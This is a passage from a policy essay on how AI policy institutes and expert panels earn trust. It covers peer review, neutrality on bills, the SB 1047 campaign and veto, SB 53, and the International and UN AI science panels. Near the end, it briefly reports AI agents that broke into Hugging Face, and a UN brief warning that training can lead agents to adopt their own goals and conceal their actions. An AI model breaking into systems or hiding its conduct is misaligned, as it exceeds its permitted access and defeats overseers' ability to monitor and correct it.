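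Forecasting takes research time, and an analyst who publishes her scores risks embarrassment. The argument that scores raise trust is plausible. It is based on how Sobel's adviser builds a reputation, and it depends on officials looking at the scores.

### Outside review and its cost

Outside review addresses the concern that nobody competent has checked the work. On Think Tanks describes a formal process in which review is mandatory and in writing, with rules on which publications need it, who chooses the reviewers and what they look for. The choice of reviewers matters because an author who picks her own may pick her friends. CCST, which advises California's government on science, keeps reviewers' names confidential until it publishes a study. An AI policy institute could also have a manager choose at least one reviewer who disagrees with the author, and could publish the review with the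 author's reply.

Without such rules, an institute whose staff all fear catastrophe can send a report to three outsiders who share that fear and truthfully call it peer-reviewed. Officials may not distinguish this from a more rigorous review, since the People Lab found that policymakers paid little attention to how well a study's design supported its claims. Review is therefore easier to justify as a way to catch mistakes than as a way to raise trust.

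Small organisations may not be able to afford much review. If a five-person institute published 20 reports a year and paid three reviewers $1,000 each per report, it would spend $60,000 a year, perhaps as much as a junior researcher's salary. It could save money by sending only the reports that recommend a law out for review, or by swapping reviews with an institute it often disagrees with.

Another easy substitute is to show an idea early to the officials most likely to object. Moss and a colleague took their plan for a US development finance agency to Senator Bob Corker, who called it "a terrible idea" at the first meeting. They answered his objections, and by the third conversation one of Corker's staff was suggesting improvements. Moss says most attempts to influence policy fail, so this success may not be typical. Officials are also better at judging whether a plan is workable than whether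 the science behind it is sound.

### Working with opponents and publishing unwelcome results

An organisation can address the suspicion that it buries results that hurt its own side by publishing them. GovAI, for example, asks which existing regulations governments may need to amend or remove because of AI, as well as what new rules would do. Publishing such results can do the organisation serious harm, because allies may feel betrayed and opponents will quote them. Models like Calvert's imply that accepting this harm should raise trust in the organisation, at least when the results damage something it really wants.

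In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. Suppose one analyst expects audits to catch 80% of dangerous flaws and another expects 30%. They could plant 100 such flaws across several models and agree that the result would support the first analyst if audits found more than 60, support the second if they found fewer than 50, and be inconclusive otherwise. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, did something similar when they worked together on a poll.

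A joint study by researchers who disagree answers the suspicion that one of them chose a test her side was bound to win. Such a study takes time, requires a willing opponent, and can't settle disagreements about values. Readers would plausibly trust it more than two rival studies, but this is an argument rather than a tested finding.

### Admitting mistakes

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on admitting errors. It analysed the responses of 337 people who read an invented interview with a psychologist. Depending on the version, he either volunteered that one of his past studies was probably wrong or insisted that it had no weaknesses. He then said he would adopt many, some or no methodological reforms.

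Readers rated Romberg as more honest and well-meaning if he admitted the flaws, and no less competent. Admitting them didn't affect how credible readers expected his future research to be, but his response to calls for reform did. They rated its credibility at about 4.2 on a six-point scale if he promised reforms and 2.9 if he refused. In a second experiment, the researchers traced the effect of self-criticism mainly to the version that contained no self-criticism, which suggests that denying flaws hurts a researcher's reputation more than admitting them helps it.

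The participants came from mailing lists and social media, so officials might react differently. Altenmüller and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest but less expert. In two other studies they cite, telling the public about open data and similar reforms had no effect on trust in psychology or reduced it. An AI policy institute should therefore correct its errors, but shouldn't expect a page about its high standards to increase trust.

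Researchers often avoid correcting themselves. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* attributes this partly to the time corrections take and partly to the fear that admitting one flaw will discredit everything else they have written. Some errors are easier to prevent than to correct. On Think Tanks' *Walking the talk* (2026) recommends that a human researcher check every AI-generated claim, statistic and citation against its primary source.

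### Declining to take positions on bills

An organisation that takes no position on bills avoids the suspicion that its research exists to support a campaign. It also leaves its researchers free to disagree with one another. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, states in its *Funding Policy* that it doesn't advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, though its publications may include researchers' views on which actions would promote security. The distinction makes sense inside CSET, but an official who reads a recommendation under CSET's name may take it for the organisation's own.

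IAPS has advised the government as an institution. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the White House science office suggestions for building trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries. An organisation can give such advice and still stay out of fights over particular bills.

An institute that stays silent on a bill withholds advice from legislators while they are deciding on its wording, when they need it most. It can still provide some of that advice by explaining what each clause would do without saying how to vote. The evidence that neutrality protects trust is indirect, because Nature endorsed a candidate rather than a bill, and Brookings differed from Heritage in many ways besides its neutrality.

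A written policy of neutrality doesn't prevent accusations of bias. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, refuse work that "appears to be advocacy" and avoid sponsors who may be seen as advocates. *The National Academies are politically corrupted*, an article in the Washington Examiner, still accused them of political bias. One article doesn't show how many officials agree with it.

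### Keeping funders out of the editing

Readers who know who paid for a report may still wonder whether the funder changed it. IAPS and GovAI both refuse gifts they think might compromise their independence, but limiting what donors can do after giving requires a separate rule. CSET takes money from Microsoft and Nvidia as well as foundations, and says policymakers' questions and its staff's judgement determine its research agenda. A think tank could go further by writing into each grant agreement that the funder can't edit, delay or veto a publication, and publishing that clause. This would cost almost nothing unless a donor withdrew.

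Pressure can also come from the think tank's own managers, as Barry Lynn found at New America. CIPE, which promotes private enterprise abroad, recommends a firewall between executives and scholars, along with enough donors that none can dictate the research agenda. A firewall is harder to build in a five-person institute, where the director probably both raises the money and edits the reports. Firewalls may plausibly raise trust, though outsiders can rarely see whether one works.

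*AI Governance* (2026) proposes a new research institute, protected from its donor's influence by an endowment that the donor could never take back. To spend $5 million a year by drawing 4% annually, the institute would need an endowment of $125 million, almost eleven times the grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for IAPS. The donor might still influence the institute's purpose and its first board.

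The proposal would also put the institute far from any political capital, to protect it from politics. GovAI is doing the opposite. It hopes to expand its US policy team from six researchers to perhaps dozens, with Washington at the centre of its plans. Researchers who work far from officials may find it easier to ignore political pressure, but they will have fewer chances to hear officials' objections to their ideas.

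## Research organisations as advocates in the fight over SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety does research, but it also has a lobbying arm, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. CSET, another research organisation, doesn't lobby for specific actions.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to reduce catastrophic risk from future AI models. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final version covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and versions of them fine-tuned (trained further) for more than $10 million. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack on vital infrastructure causing more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to follow a written safety plan, publish it with sensitive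 parts removed, pay for a yearly outside audit and be able to shut down any covered model they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer once serious harm had happened or was about to happen. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

### Who wrote the bill

In mid-2023 Wiener announced that he wanted to legislate on AI safety, and he asked several organisations to help work out the details. Three of them became the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that help draft a bill and campaign for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.

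Nathan Calvin, who later moved to Encode, was then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel. In a podcast interview quoted by Pirate Wires, a newsletter critical of the bill, he said policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking the Center for help. The Center created the Action Fund partly to have "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". Calvin said charities can't do such work, but US law lets them lobby within limits.

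Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the Fund gave technical advice, and that Wiener and his staff made the final decision on everything in the bill. Both accounts could be true, because a senator can approve every clause and still depend on sponsors for the wording.

Some parts of the bill have clearer origins. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford enough computing power. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed making outside audits compulsory from 2028. Anthropic asked for the amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before any harm was imminent.

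The three sponsors were open issue advocates. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) named them on the first page of its April analysis, where legislators could see their role. It was harder for legislators to find out that the Center's director had his own company.

### Hendrycks, Li and their companies

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, announced its public launch. Pirate Wires argued that week that he had a conflict of interest, because the bill would force large developers to undergo safety audits and Gray Swan might profit from them. Unless Hendrycks had told the legislators about the company, they probably could not have considered it when he testified.

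Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accountant's, which check whether a company did what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he took no part in such work. Pirate Wires answered that an accounting firm would still need data about the model, and that developers might use Gray Swan's tools to collect it.

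The newsletter was right that Gray Swan could have gained from the bill without auditing anyone, but it had no evidence that Hendrycks had shaped the bill for that purpose. The history of the audit rule counts slightly against the idea. The April version required audits only "as appropriate", and the Assembly committee proposed the firm requirement in June, although the sponsors may have encouraged it.

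On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an adviser with no pay or equity. Fortune (2024) reports that Hendrycks also announced the divestment on X. Gray Swan did not say what the stake was worth. Astral Codex Ten puts it at about $20 million, but that figure comes from an admirer and depends on how one values a company that had launched nine days earlier. Gray Swan also said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor.

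Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in Fortune on 6 August. *'The Godmother of AI'* (2024) argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, cripple academic research and discourage open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Fortune's author note described her only as a computer scientist. Neither the note nor the article mentioned that she had founded an AI company, World Labs, or that its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm leading the campaign against the bill.

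Eight House Democrats cited Li's article when they urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also cited it, describing Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic". According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither the Democrats' letter nor Pelosi's statement mentioned World Labs. In *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, the state Chamber of Commerce introduced Li as a professor and co-director of a Stanford institute.

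World Labs had raised $230 million by October (Brice 2024, *'Godmother of AI' wants everyone to have a place*). The company would have had to spend more than 40% of that training a single model before the bill's $100 million threshold applied, so the bill might never have affected it directly. Andreessen Horowitz had a more obvious interest. The American Prospect reports that it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook, which both opposed the bill.

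| | Dan Hendrycks | Fei-Fei Li |
|---|---|---|
| **Position on the bill** | For | Against |
| **Company** | Co-founded Gray Swan | Founded and ran World Labs |
| **Possible interest** | More demand for safety tools | Future compliance costs, and an investor that opposed the bill |
| **What the public could see at the time** | Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks after he testified | Her article and author's note didn't mention World Labs |
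| **What happened next** | He gave up his stake and became an unpaid adviser | She still ran World Labs in October |

By METR's test, Hendrycks and Li should both have mentioned their companies when they spoke about the bill, because a reasonable outsider would have wanted to know. Hendrycks dealt with his conflict more thoroughly, but this was easier for him because he could give up his shares and keep his main job, whereas Li would have had to give up the company she ran. She could still have disclosed her company in one sentence of her article, and the members of Congress who relied on her could have done the same in their letter.

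Founding Gray Swan and World Labs does not prove that Hendrycks or Li argued in bad faith. Hendrycks's charity was working on catastrophic risk well before Gray Swan launched, and Li's concern for universities fits her job at Stanford. But Li also called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment" without mentioning CalCompute, the part of the bill meant to give academics more computing power. Readers could find that omission by comparing her article with the bill, without knowing who had invested in World Labs.

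### Professors on both sides, and what the text said

The day after Li's article appeared, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership*. Bengio and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. Researchers at Caltech wrote a letter against the bill, arguing that developers would find it "virtually impossible" to give the assurances it demanded.

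Think tanks campaigned against the bill too. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a joint letter, the signatories acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted changes in good faith, but still wanted a veto because they objected to regulating how companies develop models.

The civil servants in Doberstein's experiments gave more credence to academics, but doing so was little help to legislators when famous professors stood on both sides of the bill. They needed to know which professors had described it correctly. Brookings tried to answer that question in a commentary on 27 September, which compared disputed claims with the bill's text. It urged Newsom to base his decision on what the bill said, but did not tell him whether to sign it.

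The Caltech letter did badly in this comparison. When the researchers wrote it, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Y Combinator, a startup investor, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly lying. Legislators later replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

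Li's claim about open-source AI was harder to judge. She wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because people would be less willing to write code and collaborate if they feared that the programs they built on might be deleted. Her argument depends on whether the bill required developers to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The June version required them to be able to shut down "a covered model" and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Li could reasonably have read the first phrase as including downloaded copies. The Assembly committee told the open-source community it could "rest easy", but repeated the ambiguous definition in the same analysis. Legislators fixed the wording in August, after Li's article. The passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten is therefore too strong in saying that she made the claim "falsely".

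Brookings was too hard on another opponent, Andreessen Horowitz, when it said the firm had misread the bill as applying to fine-tuning regardless of cost. The firm's statement had some basis in the text, because the June version set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, only a minimum of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching that minimum would cost about $30 million, so small startups had little reason to worry.

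In Pielke's terms, Brookings acted as a science arbiter, though it concentrated on opponents' errors and scrutinised supporters' claims less. The Assembly committee's analysis, which readers might also have expected to be neutral, called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and said they were the least Californians should expect.

The Brookings commentary came too late to help legislators, who had finished amending the bill a month earlier. A similar analysis in June could have helped them separate real drafting problems from imaginary ones before they changed the text. Newsom vetoed the bill two days after the commentary appeared, but his veto didn't rest on any of the errors it had identified. In October 2025 a TechCrunch article, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, cited the commentary in recalling the fight.

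### Support from 28% to 80%

Both sides also commissioned polls. The Action Fund paid for the first, reported in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The pollsters told voters that AI might shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and that the bill would require companies to test for such dangers. They gave no argument against the bill, and 77% of respondents supported it.

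In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, the Chamber of Commerce's pollster, Rosenblatt (2024), told voters that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". He gave no argument for the bill, and only 28% supported it. His question was the more misleading of the two, because few small startups could afford to train a model that the bill would cover.

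The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several polls. After critics objected to the earlier ones, its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and an opponent of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports that the main question described the bill's requirements and gave each side's arguments. Opponents warned that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, while supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

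| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, May** | Action Fund | 77% | Not given |
| **California, August** | Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| **United States, September** | Economic Security Project Action | 80% | Not given |
| **California, September** | AIPI and Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

The joint result is the most credible of the four, because each side had a chance to reject wording that favoured the other. It was 15 points below the Action Fund's figure and 34 above the Chamber's. But many of the 1,018 people in the poll may have known little about the bill beyond what the question told them. The lead for the bill's supporters also shrank as respondents heard more, from 37 points on the first question to 26 after they heard more of each side's arguments, and to 15 after they heard which public figures were on each side.

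The polls also produced different results on who should regulate AI, and a legislator could have accurately quoted either. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said the federal government was best placed to make AI policy and 25% said the states. The joint poll asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted the state to take the lead while 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

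The sponsors kept using their own 77% figure from May. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) cited it four days after the joint poll finished. On the day of the veto, the sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters. By then they could have cited the joint poll, which a leading critic had helped produce. It also showed a large majority in support, and opponents would have found it much harder to dismiss.

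### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, which had to approve the Assembly's changes. Opposition had grown over the summer, but the bill still passed both chambers by more than three to one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said regulation should rest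 on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, and had not raised his objections while there was time to change it. Newsom was right that a model's cost is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. But the bill would still have covered large models even if it missed some dangerous small ones, and his veto left both uncovered. In calling for evidence, Newsom also overlooked what the bill would have produced. Safety plans, audits and incident reports are the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend as a way to find out how serious the danger is.

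Supporters had other explanations for the veto. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the power of a rich industry. Astral Codex Ten blamed wealthy investors, especially Ron Conway, a Newsom donor who had helped the governor survive the 2021 recall election. The American Prospect reported before the veto that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. These ties show that opponents had access to him, but not that they changed his mind.

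It is equally hard to tell how much Li influenced Newsom. She had also called the bill's threshold arbitrary and said the bill failed to address harms such as deepfakes. Newsom named her to an expert group he set up the same day to advise on AI rules. But he could have found those objections in many other places.

### What the campaign gained and cost

The sponsors' clearest achievement was helping to get a bill about catastrophic risk through both houses of the legislature in California, the most populous state. Wiener had planned to legislate before he approached them, so he might have introduced a bill without their help, but he would have needed technical advice from someone. The campaign also made AI companies take positions on a specific bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk endorsed the bill days after speaking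 with Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety.

The downsides of advocacy are also partly documented. Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan. To win Anthropic's support, Wiener weakened the attorney general's powers under the bill, which Newsom vetoed anyway. Opponents also attacked the sponsors over their funding and friends. When someone posted a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Fortune, 2024). Tan expected his readers to distrust the people behind the bill, so he didn't need to discuss the bill itself.

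It is unclear whether the campaign damaged the Center for AI Safety's credibility as a research organisation. To find out, somebody would have had to ask legislators' aides before and after the fight how much they trusted the Center's research. Doberstein's results suggest that some would have trusted its research less once they saw the Center as an advocacy group. But aides who were already wary of the Center because of its warnings about extinction might not have changed their minds.

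Participants disagree about the bill's other effects. Calvin and Wiener both had good reason to find something positive in its defeat. Calvin said the bill had "inspired a national movement", and Wiener said it had greatly advanced the international debate on AI safety.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the fight also won over some people on the left, who had accused AI safety groups of exaggerating the technology's power on behalf of the companies that sell it. That accusation became harder to believe when the groups backed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The blog cites sympathetic articles in two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs. These articles are evidence that some writers changed their minds, but they provide little evidence about legislators.

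Ball feared that these new allies would turn the safety movement into a general anti-technology cause. Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Ball said many of them disliked AI in general and knew little about catastrophic risk. Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, was narrower, and Ball called it a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

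## Expert panels set up to be honest brokers

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom named a group of experts to advise California on rules for frontier AI. Professors had contradicted one another about the bill for the previous two months, so a group that belonged to neither camp was appealing. Pielke recommends committees for a similar reason. One analyst rarely knows enough about engineering, law and economics to list every sensible option, and she may overlook the ones she dislikes. A colleague with different views is likely to notice what she left out.

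An expert panel can serve as an honest broker only if its members disagree and readers can see what they disagree about. If the members all think alike, they will overlook the same options. If they delete every sentence that any member objects to, they may offer officials fewer options than a careful analyst working alone would.

| Panel | Who chose its members | Does it recommend policies? | How it handles disagreement |
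|---|---|---|---|
| **California working group** | The governor picked the leaders | It favoured some principles but backed no bill | Took public comments on a draft |
| **International AI Safety Report** | Governments nominated advisers, and Yoshua Bengio led the writing | No | Describes where experts disagree |
| **UN scientific panel** | The secretary-general proposed 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them | No | Reports a "broad consensus" |
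| **Office of Technology Assessment** | Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, oversaw a professional staff | No, but it set out options | Outside advisers commented without having to endorse the result |

Only the Office of Technology Assessment fully fits Pielke's description of an honest broker. The two international panels are closer to science arbiters, and the California group argued for some kinds of policy over others.

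### California's working group and SB 53

Newsom chose three leaders: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment and later joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released the final report in June. They took no position on any bill, but used the history of tobacco, energy and the early internet to argue for principles such as making developers disclose more about their safety practices.

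Senator Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its public computing cluster. In July he added transparency rules, which he presented as based on the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| **Publishing safety practices** | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
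| **Reporting serious incidents** | Makes developers tell the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days |
| **Protecting whistleblowers** | Protects employees who work on safety and report catastrophic risks |
| **Evaluation by outsiders** | Makes large developers say how far outsiders were involved, but doesn't make them hire any |
| **Thresholds that use more than computing power** | Applies the heaviest duties to developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |

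The match is close, but most of these ideas were already in SB 1047. The group's main contribution was probably political. Wiener could now cite experts Newsom had picked, and Newsom could sign a law on catastrophic risk without appearing to reverse himself. The new law does not include SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, its shutdown requirement or its compulsory audits.

Open advocates still did the campaigning. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a co-sponsor. The experts made the subject respectable and the sponsors sought the votes, which supports Pielke's view that a democracy needs both honest brokers and issue advocates.

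The group did not treat a company tie as disqualifying, since Li helped lead it while running World Labs. She could not practically have recused herself, because the report covered the whole industry. World Labs would have needed more than $500 million in annual revenue to face SB 53's heaviest duties, so her financial interest in the result was probably small. But readers could work that out only if they knew about the company, which is a good reason for panels to publish members' interests.

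The leaders' shared opinions may have mattered more than the stock they owned. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar all signed the 2025 article in Science on evidence-based AI policy, as did two of the report's main writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer. No prominent supporter of SB 1047 was among the leaders. A governor who has just vetoed a bill can appoint able and honest people who he is fairly sure won't ask him to revive it.

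### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023, to summarise what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls it the best such summary available. Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could edit it. They recommended no policies.

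Bengio does recommend policies. He signed a letter supporting SB 1047 after his team published the interim version of the report in May 2024 and before it published the first full version in January 2025. He has also signed public calls to pause or prohibit the development of more powerful AI.

There is a good case that Bengio can do both. He states his views openly, so officials can allow for them, and a rule against chairs with strong opinions would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. His co-authors also limit his influence on the report. Contributors to the 2025 edition included Stephen Casper and Bommasani, who took opposite sides on how much evidence should come before regulation, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. The team wrote that expert opinion on the chance of losing control of AI varied greatly,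 a weaker statement than Bengio might have made alone.

Critics can reply that a chair can influence which topics get a chapter, who writes it and what goes in the summary, and that readers can't see this influence in the text. Bengio's advocacy may also gain authority from his position. If a newspaper introduces him as the chair of an international scientific report and then quotes his support for a bill, readers may think that the other authors support it too. A legislator who dislikes the bill may also decide that the report is part of the campaign for it.

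The variety of contributors is a strong answer to the worry that the text is biased, but it doesn't reduce the confusion over whom Bengio speaks for. He could reduce it by saying, whenever he backs a bill, that the report takes no position on it. Governments could also appoint a second chair who is less worried about catastrophe. Panel members who thought the summary overstated the danger could then appeal to someone equal in rank to Bengio.

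AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed drafts of the report. They could correct technical errors that outsiders would have missed, but they had an interest in how the report described their products. The writers had the final say, so the companies could only try to persuade them.

### The UN panel's appointment and independence

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the secretary-general put forward 40, with no more than two of any nationality. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2 (Euronews, 2026). Although the selection was open and balanced, the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against the appointments. Ukraine abstained because it thought Russia's nominee might have a conflict of interest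 through his links with a state-owned bank, according to the UN's account of the debate.

The UN's AI panel must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UN can't review or approve its findings. Governments have more say over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries they approve line by line, although scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the AI panel some guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. His account comes from one side of the dispute, since he represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

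The negotiators compromised on a vague resolution with no rules of procedure, so the panel's leaders had to decide how to report disagreements and manage conflicts of interest. They also had to write a report for a meeting in July 2026, four months after the members first met.

Negotiators agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have been easier to defend in public, but it would have excluded people who know how companies build AI systems. Four members also can't outvote the other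 36.

### Dissent in the panel's first report

The members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI affirm a "broad consensus" in their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point, but they don't say who disagreed with what. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the General Assembly had asked the panel to document disagreements as well as agreement. Dignum discloses that she served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

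The objection matters most for catastrophic risk. Suppose 30 of the 40 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. They could all accept a sentence saying that most experts consider a catastrophe very unlikely, even though their average estimate is 5.75%. An official who would act at 5% might do nothing after reading that sentence but act after seeing the estimates. She could also ask the ten why they were so worried.

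Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't question those members' integrity. They want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a different bias in the panel's definition of AI. He argues that the definition leaves out the people who develop and train AI, and that this apparently neutral wording makes it harder to hold them responsible.

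The UN panel isn't a fully independent check on the International AI Safety Report either. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, contributed to the 2025 edition of the report. If the panel and the report warn of the same danger, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two separate opinions would be.

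The chairs can still give their own views despite the ban on prescribing policy. Presenting the July report, Bengio called for "a coordinated international and democratic approach" to AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. This is a recommendation, though one so general that few governments would object to it.

### The donors behind the experts

On 21 September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

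Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, although the panel has "independent" in its name.

Such ties can arise through donors. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million. As with Redwood Research's investigation of the same incident, the ties alone can't show which way the brief on OpenAI might be biased.

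The UN already required members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. But the panel published none of these disclosures in its July report. It listed its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues had complained about both omissions more than two months before the Byline Times article. If the panel had published its members' interests in July, Ahmed would have had much less to expose.

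Other scientific bodies disclose their experts' interests to different degrees. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC's conflict of interest policy covers the panel's leaders, lead authors, review editors and technical staff (IPCC, 2024). The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency's model seems best for the UN's AI panel, because confidential review can't reassure outsiders who already suspect the reviewers, even though it can catch a serious conflict.

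### Should a conference lead the search for consensus?

In 2025, before the UN panel existed, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the job of building expert consensus. He argued that many people produce evidence about AI and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but nobody helps scientists reach agreement where they disagree. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so it can consult far more researchers than a panel of 40.

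He suggested an inexpensive trial in which NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that compare conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys before and after. The group would start with technical questions legislators need answered, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether training compute is a good way to decide which developers a law should cover. It would leave aside whether governments should regulate AI at all.

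Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, and that its peer review already shapes what scientists believe. He expects others to object that AI researchers are too divided. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed bitterly before the IPCC, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it.

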